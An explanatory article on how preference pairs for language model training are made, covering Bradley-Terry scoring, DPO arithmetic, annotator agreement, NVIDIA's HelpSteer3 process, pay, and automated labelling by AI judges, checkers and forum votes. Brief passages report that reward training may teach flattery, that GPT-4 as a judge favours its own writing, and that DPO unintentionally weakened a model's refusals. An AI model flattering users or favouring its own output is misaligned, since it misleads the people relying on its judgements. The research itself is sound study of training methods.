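# Making preference pairs for language model training: human annotation, automated filtering and annotation guidelines

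## What is a preference pair, and how does training use it?

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" In an example from researcher Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on training language models, one response reads "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The other reads "Paris." An annotator, a person who judges which response is better, picks the longer one. The training data then contains the prompt, the long answer marked chosen, and the short answer marked rejected. It does not include the annotator's reason, so nobody can tell from the pair alone whether the long answer was chosen for its facts or just for its length.

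Developers use such pairs in post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus. By then the model can produce many kinds of answer to the same question, and the aim is to make the better kinds more likely. A program can check the answers to some tasks, but nobody can write a scoring rule for most requests, such as explaining an idea or making a letter kinder. People can still say which of two attempts they prefer. The core intuition is that people and models can both tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject. The general practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though much of the feedback now comes from software.

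### The decisions behind a pair

Making the Paris pair required four decisions: where to get the prompt, which models would write the responses, who or what would compare them, and whether to keep the result.

Prompts come from real users' conversations or from other language models. The main choice for responses is whether to sample them from the model in training or a close relative of it, which makes them on-policy, or from unrelated models. Lambert reports a common assumption that on-policy data works best, because models phrase things differently and a comparison helps most when it concerns text the model would plausibly write. But in *Lecture 6* of the same course, he also describes later work in which the quality gap between the two responses mattered more than which models wrote them. In one example, the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one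 from a model about a fiftieth of the size.

The label can come from a person, an AI judge (a language model prompted to compare or score responses) or a simple rule. Lambert illustrates the rule with the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." A developer samples one response with the second sentence included and one without it, and a line of code checks which response is all lowercase, so no one has to read either.

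Pairs can be selected both before and after labelling. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, and Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, point out that generating responses is cheap while human labels are expensive. They therefore propose generating a large pool of responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. After labelling, a filter may discard more pairs, often by score.

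When a dataset does well or badly, it is hard to tell which of these choices was responsible. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate their effects by varying one component at a time. They gathered responses from 17 open models, used a larger language model to score eight responses per prompt from 0 to 9, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model the same way each time. Changing the scoring method added 1.78 points to the average over six benchmarks, changing the selection of prompts added 1.07, and changing how they matched responses into pairs added 2.46. Each change was added on top of the previous ones, so a different order might have produced different gains for each. Still, more than half of the total gain came from prompt selection and pairing rather than the labels, so disappointing results are not necessarily the annotators' fault.

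### Chosen does not mean correct

The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. In the Paris pair, a historian might not accept the chosen response's phrase "the capital since 987", because the French court sat at Versailles for most of the century before the Revolution. An annotator who puts accuracy above everything else could reasonably reverse the label, as could one who thinks a short question deserves a short answer.

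A preference pair can also be useful when both responses are wrong. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) built datasets entirely from such pairs. They sampled answers to problems with known solutions, threw out every correct answer, and had language models judge which of the remaining answers was less wrong. In one task, the shortest route through a network has length 5, so an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. The judges matched the reference ordering at most about 71% of the time, but training on 4,000 of these pairs still made the model's wrong answers less wrong and, in the best case, turned 7% of its answers into correct ones.

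### From comparisons to scores

A verdict that one answer beat another is not yet something a model can train on. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which assigns each response a score r and makes the chance of a win depend on the gap between scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the long Paris answer (A) scores 2.0 and the short one (B) scores 1.2, the gap is 0.8. σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that A will win 69 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same prediction because, as Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, only the difference between scores matters. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, comparisons alone can't establish whether a 2.0 on one prompt is better than a 1.5 on another.

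The model treats each label as a random draw, so the other 31 verdicts, which favor B, are not mistakes. Some labels for B are expected when the two responses are closely matched.

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs to produce these scores. It is usually a language model with one small added layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose the long answer and 1.17 if the annotator chose the short one, so training changes the scores more when the label disagrees with them. In classic RLHF, reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely while penalising drift from the starting model.

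Giving each response a single score is a strong simplification. Lambert's lecture on preferences says that real judgements can break the assumptions behind it because they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular on complex material. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three preferences. Annotators also often mark how much better a response is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but standard training reduces "slightly better" and "much better" to the same "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

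### What DPO does with a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal of the reinforcement learning step, which is high average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. That goal has an exact solution: multiply each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

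r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share that prompt, Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, and so the term cancels. This leaves the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

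- x is the prompt, and y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected responses (w for winner, l for loser).
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes response y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely training holds the model to the reference. A large β keeps it near.
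- σ is the logistic function again, and log is the natural logarithm.

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. Each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. For the Paris pair, suppose the model initially gives the long answer a probability of 0.10 and the short one 0.20, and β is 0.5. Real probabilities for whole sentences are usually much smaller, but the arithmetic is the same. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The other rows show possible results of training.

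| Case | Long answer | Short answer | Loss on the label used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Right label (long answer chosen) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Flipped label (short answer chosen) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Right label, both probabilities fall | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

A flipped label pushes the model in the wrong direction, and the loss falls just as it does with a correct label, so the training curve doesn't reveal the error. Rafailov and colleagues weight each pair by how strongly the model's current ranking contradicts the label. If the model has reached the second row and then sees the same pair with the label reversed, the pair gets a weight of two-thirds instead of one-third. A wrong label therefore pushes harder against a ranking the better the model has learned it, and some variants of DPO soften the loss for that reason.

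In the last row of the table, the chosen response has become less likely than before. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, which widens if the rejected response's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more practical test, training a Llama model on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, so correct labels are not enough to make a pair safe to train on. *Unintentional Unalignment* traces the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations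 in the model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall in both probabilities on test data, so the effect is not limited to the examples the model trained on.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability if the response truly wins more often than the model's current probabilities imply, and a response that never appears in the data gets no preference signal. If 69% of annotators prefer the long Paris answer and the data reflects that, DPO should raise the answer's probability less and less as its implied win rate nears 69%. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so the preferred response appears to win 100% of the time.

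DPO is still in use. Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, as models whose training included it. He considers DPO a way to get a good model, but not the best one.

### Measuring agreement

A flipped label looks the same as a correct one in a data file, and there is usually no answer key, so the common check is to have a second annotator label the same pairs and compare the results. Raw agreement is the share of pairs that both annotators label the same way. Some disagreement is inevitable. For example, if two people independently choose according to the Bradley-Terry odds of 69 to 31 on the Paris pair, they will agree only 57% of the time.

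Some agreement is also luck, since two people tossing coins would match on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

"Observed" is the raw agreement. "Chance" is the agreement to expect if each annotator picked at random but chose A and B at their usual rates. Suppose two annotators agree on 85 of 100 pairs. If each picks A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for both picking A plus 0.5 × 0.5 for both picking B, or 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each picks A about 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, with the same raw agreement. In the second case, each annotator picked B about ten times, but they both picked B on the same pair only two or three times, so there is little sign that they recognise the same exceptions.

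The same thing happens with real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who sorted the left eyes of 60 dogs into fit and unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18, because nearly every eye was fit. Artificially rebalancing the categories while keeping the same 53 agreements raised kappa to 0.77. Kowalska and colleagues advise caution when comparing kappas between studies with different category balances, and call the popular cut-offs for "fair" or "good" agreement somewhat arbitrary.

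In preference pairs, the balance between the labels A and B, and therefore kappa, depends partly on how answers are assigned to the labels. Suppose two annotators agree on 85 of 100 pairs, and each picks the longer answer 90% of the time. If A always stands for the longer answer, kappa is 0.17. If the order is shuffled and A is whichever answer appeared on the left, each annotator picks A about half the time, and kappa is 0.70 for the same choices. Kappa is hard to interpret without knowing what the labels stood for, because the higher value includes agreement that comes from a shared preference for length, which is largely removed from the lower one.

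When annotators use a graded scale, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If one annotator chooses "A much better", the penalty is larger when the other chooses "B much better" than when the other chooses "A slightly better".

All of these figures also depend on which pairs the team includes. If it drops the 15 disputed pairs first, raw agreement on the remaining 85 is 100% and kappa is 1, however reliable the annotators were.

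## How do people label preference pairs?

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released in March 2025, is one of the few large labelling projects with a published account of its methods (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 40,476 pairs covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions worked on it. Each pair needed at least three separate verdicts, so the dataset contains more than 120,000 human judgements.

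### Recruiting annotators

NVIDIA hired annotators through two vendors. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited and managed the annotators for general, science and code questions. Translated, a translation company, did the same for the other languages. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed experience as software engineers, and Translated's annotators had to be fluent in the language they judged. Most of the general annotators (57%) were in the United States, while the code annotators were in the United States (25%), India (20%), Egypt (15%) and other countries.

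Earlier projects were much smaller and screened for other things. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that they were chosen by testing how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Anthropic screened more loosely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that roughly 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had produced about 80% of their early data. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. This saved a lot of checking, but when the researchers later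 compared the workers' choices with their own, agreement was poor.

### Prompts and responses

The HelpSteer3 prompts came from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues sampled them by topic and complexity, or by language, so that the most common kinds of request would not dominate. They removed unsafe prompts, and annotators skipped any that remained, along with requests for medical, legal or financial advice. As a result, a model can learn little about refusing from this dataset.

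OpenAI's contractors wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT, because hardly anyone was sending instructions to a language model yet. Once customers could try an early version, OpenAI sampled from the prompts they submitted, taking at most 200 per user.

For each HelpSteer3 prompt, two different models wrote the responses. They came from a pool of 17 models with 2 billion to 340 billion parameters. Many prompts were the latest message in a longer conversation in which ChatGPT had written the earlier replies. Wang and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from models in their pool but left the user's messages unchanged, so a user sometimes seems to respond to text that isn't in the conversation. They read about a hundred of the edited conversations and judged this problem rare.

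A fixed pool suits a dataset meant for many users, but the responses are not on-policy for most users' models. Anthropic instead collected part of its data by giving its workers a newly trained model roughly every week for about five weeks, which produced 22,000 comparisons of the latest versions' responses.

### Which response comes first

Annotators may favour whichever response they see first or last. Projects usually shuffle the order separately for each annotator, so that this bias adds random noise instead of consistently favouring one response.

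Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that in the predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset, Response 2 won 41.6% of the time and Response 1 only 36.5%. They suggest that stronger models may have landed in the second slot more often, or that annotators may have remembered the later response better. If every annotator had seen an independently shuffled order, only the second explanation would remain.

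The average score in HelpSteer3-Preference is −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, where zero means no lean towards either response. This average slightly understates the lean in the data, because code annotators leaned towards Response 1 (−0.128) while everyone else leaned a little towards Response 2. Both leans are small for this scale. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they ordered the responses.

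### What the annotator fills in

With the conversation and both responses on screen, a HelpSteer3 annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and clarity, then picks one verdict:

- −3, −2 or −1: Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better.
- 1, 2 or 3: Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better.
- Neither response is valid.

The annotator then writes a reason of 10 to 50 words. They may search the web to check facts but may not use a language model. Web search matters because workers don't always check facts without being asked to. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers with broken links.

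Each part of this form reflects a choice that other projects made differently.

**Two responses or several.** Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine responses and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, which is far quicker than collecting each comparison separately. But a ranking can't record circular preferences, and its pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on each response up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

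Workers can compare replies at a single turn or throughout a conversation. Anthropic's workers chatted with the model and chose between two replies at every turn. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and each conversation typically produced about four comparisons. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to elicit harmful replies and picked the *more harmful* of the two, so the conversations became increasingly harmful. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise having workers pick the better reply instead.

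In this design the person who asks the question also judges the answer. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the worry that such a judge may reward flattery. NVIDIA used strangers' prompts, which avoids this risk, but the annotator then has to guess what the stranger wanted.

**Ties.** The HelpSteer scale has no zero because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to commit to a choice and look harder for small differences. There is some evidence that these differences exist. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two responses had received the same helpfulness rating, the combined verdict still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. But the HelpSteer3 instructions tell an annotator who sees a tie to lean slightly towards the shorter response, so some of the −1 and 1 verdicts reflect only length. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, offers a "tie" button. Anthropic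 forced a choice but then discarded every comparison in which the worker had expressed the weakest available preference.

**Strength of preference.** Standard training discards this information, but Wang and colleagues tried using it in the 2024 work, by multiplying the usual reward model loss by the strength:

loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where m is 1, 2 or 3

A "much better" pair then counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. This weighting raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, which tests whether it ranks the better of two responses higher, from 91.5 to 92.7, a modest gain. Requiring a bigger gap between the two responses' scores for stronger preferences gave no improvement. The same group later stopped using RewardBench because top models were close to the maximum score and models could identify the better response in some pairs by its formatting.

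Preference strength is also hard to compare between groups of annotators. Scale AI's annotators mostly answered "better", while the combined ratings from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

**One label or several.** Suppose 69% of people would prefer the long answer in the Paris example. A single annotator then picks it 69% of the time, a majority of three about 77% of the time, and a majority of five about 82%. Collecting five labels for a pair instead of one costs as much as labeling four more pairs once each. Bai and colleagues chose to label more pairs, hoping that a large and diverse dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked one, while NVIDIA collected several labels per pair.

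### Turning five scores into one label

Repeated labels need a rule for combining them. HelpSteer3-Preference uses this one:

1. If any annotator answered "neither response is valid", drop the pair.
2. Keep the three scores that lie closest together and discard the others.
3. If the highest and lowest of those three are more than 2 apart, drop the pair.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

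In the Paris pair, Response 1 is the short answer and Response 2 is the long one. If five annotators score the pair −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2. These differ by at most 1, so the pair stays in the dataset. The average of those three scores is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the dataset records the long answer as "better".

Two of the five annotators preferred the short answer, one of them strongly, and the plain average of all five scores is exactly zero. The final label reflects neither the disagreement nor that average. The table compares this pair with others. Its second and third sets of scores are examples from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which used the same arithmetic.

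| Scores | Closest three | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 2: Response 2 is better |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | Dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 0: no preference |
| 2, 2, 3, neither | – | – | Dropped |

The third row is a tie even though two of its three annotators prefer Response 1, a larger majority than the three out of five in the first row. This happens because the rule discards a dissenting rating only when it is far from the others. Pairs that end at zero stay in the published dataset, but Wang and colleagues leave them out when they train reward models. In the 2024 dataset, 10% of tasks failed the test in step 3 and another 22% of samples ended at zero.

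This is reasonable because an annotator who misread the question can produce a −3 that no one else would give, and averaging it in would spoil a sound label. But the rule doesn't distinguish careless annotators from thoughtful ones in the minority, and it inflates any agreement figure computed afterwards. Step 1 may also discard useful pairs, since one vote out of five is enough to delete a pair, and experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that pairs of wrong answers can still help training.

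### Catching careless work

Combining scores limits the damage from a bad annotator, but the project still pays for the work. The obvious check, having an expert relabel a sample and seeing how often the annotator matches, works badly for preference pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple model in which an annotator judges some share of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. On pairs like the Paris one, where two careful people agree 57% of the time, an annotator who picks at random on every fifth pair matches the expert 56% of the time, and one who always picks at random matches 50% of the time.

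Telling 56% from 57% takes a lot of pairs. Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 audited pairs per person on three of the four datasets they examined. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could mean redoing up to half of that week's pairs. They point out that a company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

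They propose showing the annotator some pairs twice. If η is the share of pairs judged with care, and δ is the chance that a careful annotator ends up guessing anyway, then

P(same answer both times) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats the same answer 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time. That gap is much easier to detect, and it does not depend on how divisive the pairs are. But this check measures only consistency. An annotator who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score. So would one who always clicks on the left, unless the responses swap sides the second time the pair is shown.

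Another method is to hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues, largely the same team, tested this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). A hidden question needs a clear answer and has to look like the others. As candidates, the researchers picked the pairs for which an existing reward model's confidence was highest. On most of the six datasets, the model's answers for the top tenth of pairs by confidence matched the human labels more than 90% of the time.

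They then ran a trial with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Some got these hidden questions, and others got traditional attention checks, which contain an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Passing the hidden questions was a better sign that someone's other labels were accurate, probably because a person who is skimming can still notice an instruction. But easy questions mainly test attention, so an annotator could get every one right and still not know enough chemistry to judge a hard chemistry answer.

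### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict. NVIDIA forbade this. Wang and colleagues say both vendors took several measures to prevent it, but don't describe the measures or report how often annotators broke the rule.

In that case, the buyer pays human rates for an AI judge's label and also gets the judge's biases, such as GPT-4's known preference for its own writing. Chatbot use can also defeat the quality checks. If three of the five annotators on a pair consult the same chatbot, their scores will probably be close together, and the rule for combining scores will keep those three and discard the scores of the two people who read the pair themselves. A chatbot would also do well on hidden questions chosen for having obvious answers, and it can write the 50-word reason.

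Vendors' countermeasures can be intrusive. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who took work with Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Her contract required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

### Contracts and weekly batches

A company that buys labels starts work well before anyone compares two responses. Lambert, who has been through the process, says that vendors have more demand than they can meet and favour large or famous customers. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the buyer has to reserve annotators weeks ahead for skills in high demand, such as mathematics and coding. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened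 legal or financial action. The default terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which is one reason so little of it is public.

Lambert's example is a small contract, worth about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks. The early batches are mostly for calibration. The buyer checks the labels, finds where the instructions were unclear, and corrects the instructions. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

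The schedule is hard for inexperienced teams. The responses are supposed to come from the buyer's latest model, so the buyer has to train on each batch and give annotators an improved model before the next batch. If the training isn't working, the team keeps receiving labels for responses from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks companies have likely spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used for a final model.

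### What annotators earn

Most public figures on pay come from job advertisements. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page that collects openings from dozens of platforms, gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. The same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* gave a median of $60 for coding work, though 54 of the 350 openings stated no rate. Pay varies widely. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at the best-paying platform and $24 at the worst. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

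These rates are what the listings offer, which may differ from what workers earn, and the job site may earn a commission when readers sign up through its links. The rates also cover every kind of AI training work, not just preference labelling. Katya's first project, for example, was writing model answers and checklists for grading them. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. An hourly rate is less useful for predicting income when work can end this suddenly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees, many of whom may have little choice.

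The figures for preference pairs are mostly private. Wang and colleagues explain that Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local cost of living, and that Translated pays at least the local minimum wage, but they give no amounts. The largest developers disclose less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Most of the documents describe what annotators were asked to do, but they include little about how the companies chose and trained them, and recent documents no longer describe how the companies collect human feedback. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

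## How are pairs produced without a person judging each one?

NVIDIA needed thousands of annotators for its pairs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data, made pairs for 200,000 prompts for one version of its Olmo 3 model without asking anyone to compare two responses. To choose the better response without annotators, developers use AI judges, programs that check answers, differences between prompts, votes on public forums, or the size of the model that wrote each response. Each method relies on an assumption that isn't visible in the finished dataset.

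### AI judges

Many later datasets follow a procedure that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) described in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, picked four models at random from a pool of 17 to write responses. GPT-4 then received all four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave the model a description of every score and required a reason for each rating.

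Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 give each response a single overall score, one response at a time. A reward model trained on those scores matched human choices on a separate question-answering dataset 62.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for one trained on the four ratings. They suggest that narrower questions produce more precise ratings, or that seeing four responses side by side keeps the scoring consistent.

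The ratings still have to become pairs. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an earlier Allen Institute model, used GPT-4o for the same four ratings and averaged them. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and the rejected one was a random pick from those with lower averages. (Stricter ways of selecting among scored responses are a form of filtering.)

Suppose the judge gives the short Paris answer 3 for helpfulness and 5 for truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, an average of 4.5. The long answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 4 for honesty and, because of the doubtful phrase "the capital since 987", 3 for truthfulness. Its average is 4.25, so the short answer is preferred. A judge that missed the problem might give the long answer 5 for truthfulness, which would raise its average to 4.75 and reverse the label. The method assumes that the judge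 can detect such problems, and that it doesn't favor longer or more polished answers when it can't.

Using several pairs from the same prompt seems to add little. In *Tulu 3*'s tests, training on 383,000 pairs built from 64,000 prompts worked about as well as training on 64,000 pairs, one per prompt. Spending the money on new prompts was more useful.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version, used to build a Chinese dataset. Language models wrote the prompts, guided by a government list of university subjects, and 65 models answered each one. That makes 2,080 possible pairs per prompt, far too many to judge, so the researchers sorted the responses into five clusters by similarity and kept one from each. At least five AI judges compared every pair of the remaining responses. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its scores to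 cancel any preference for the first or second position. They used direct comparisons because judges scoring one response at a time often gave similar responses identical scores.

A panel of AI judges protects against one model's biases only if the other models don't share them. On a sample of 300 pairs, any two of the judges agreed between 90% and 96% of the time, so adding another judge would seldom change a label. The judges could be accurate or could share the same biases, and only a comparison with human labels can help distinguish these explanations. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4's labels alone for the final preference dataset.

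### Programs that check answers

Lambert describes making pairs from math problems by using a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The developer samples several responses to a problem, runs an automatic checker on each, and pairs one that passes with one that fails.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its newer models, describes typical checkers. The institute used them for reinforcement learning, but they could also label pairs. The mathematics checker tidies the final answer and uses algebra software to compare it with a reference answer. The code checker runs the model's code on a set of tests. The instruction checker has a function for each constraint in the prompt, and a response passes only if it meets them all.

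This method needs at least one passing and one failing attempt at each problem. If a model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts will include both in 99% of cases. If it solves the problem 99% of the time, eight attempts will include a failure in only about 8% of cases. The pairs therefore come mostly from problems that are neither easy nor impossible for the model.

Checking responses with a program assumes that the part it checks represents the whole response. A mathematics checker that reads only the final answer can pass a solution with two mistakes that cancel out, and fail one that is sound until a slip in the last line. The answer key can also be wrong. For several of Olmo 3's coding datasets, a language model wrote both the solutions and the tests. The team kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then deleted the tests the solution failed. This removes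 faulty tests, but it also removes any correct test that caught an error in the solution.

### Prompts that create the difference

A developer can also build the difference into the prompts, as with the lowercase description of the ocean. Lambert gives another example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen response is the model's poem for the full request, which opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow". The rejected response is its poem for the same request without the letter rule, which opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides".

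The developer must store both poems in the dataset under the full request. Storing them under the shorter one would teach the model to start sentences with g whenever someone asks for a goldfish poem.

The method assumes that the model follows the rule when the prompt includes it and breaks it otherwise. A checker can confirm both, but it's harder to make sure that the rule is the only difference between the responses. Lambert notes that the poem written without the rule was also worse, so training on that pair rewards better poetry as well as following the rule.

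Changing a rule instead of removing it should produce closer pairs. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to tighten one constraint in a prompt, for example from "at least 2" to "at least 5". If a rule can't be tightened, as with "reply in English", the model adds another, such as using only lowercase letters. A program must be able to verify every change. A response with three examples then satisfies the original prompt but fails the new one, even though the two are almost the same.

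### Votes on public forums

People's votes on forum answers can be turned into preference pairs without any voter having to compare the two answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) treated each question on StackExchange, Reddit and Quora as a prompt. They picked two replies at random and marked the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as chosen.

The choice of forum made a large difference. When the same 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained separately on 800,000 pairs from each site, it predicted Arena visitors' choices with 62.8% accuracy using StackExchange, 60.2% using Quora and 55.1% using Reddit. Guessing would score 50%. A version trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 62.9%, which suggests that some of what voters reward there also applies to other subjects.

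StackExchange alone supplied about 15 million pairs, far more than an annotation budget could realistically buy. With more pairs, the reward models steadily improved at detecting answers with deliberate flaws, and the larger models also improved on questions with known answers. Results on tests of subjective preference showed no such trend. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that some of those tests favour longer or richer responses, while their models became less sensitive to style during training.

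Using votes as labels assumes that readers vote for quality and that both replies had a similar chance to collect votes. But a joke may get more votes than a correct answer, and an early reply has more time to collect them than a late one. Tastes also differ between communities. *PrefPalette* (2025) compares comments only within the same Reddit community, taking 10,000 pairs from each of 680 communities, or 6.8 million in all. Because people wrote the replies, none of these pairs is on-policy for a language model.

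### The larger model's answer wins

The simplest method labels responses by which model wrote them. A developer sends every prompt to a large model and a small one, usually from the same family, and marks the large model's response as chosen. The small model will sometimes write the better response, so some labels are wrong. The method assumes that these errors are rare enough to tolerate, and that no difference between the two models' writing other than quality predicts the label.

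One might expect this to work only if the large model is better than the model in training. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that it doesn't have to be. They call the difference in quality between two responses the delta, and propose that it can matter more than the quality of either response. More precisely, they claim that there are pairs for which both of these are true:

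- The chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so training the model to imitate it does harm or at best doesn't help.
- Training the model to prefer the chosen response to the rejected one makes the model better than the chosen response.

The first test used the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught the model to write more headings, and nothing in the pairs indicated how many were enough. Reversing the labels brought the number down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

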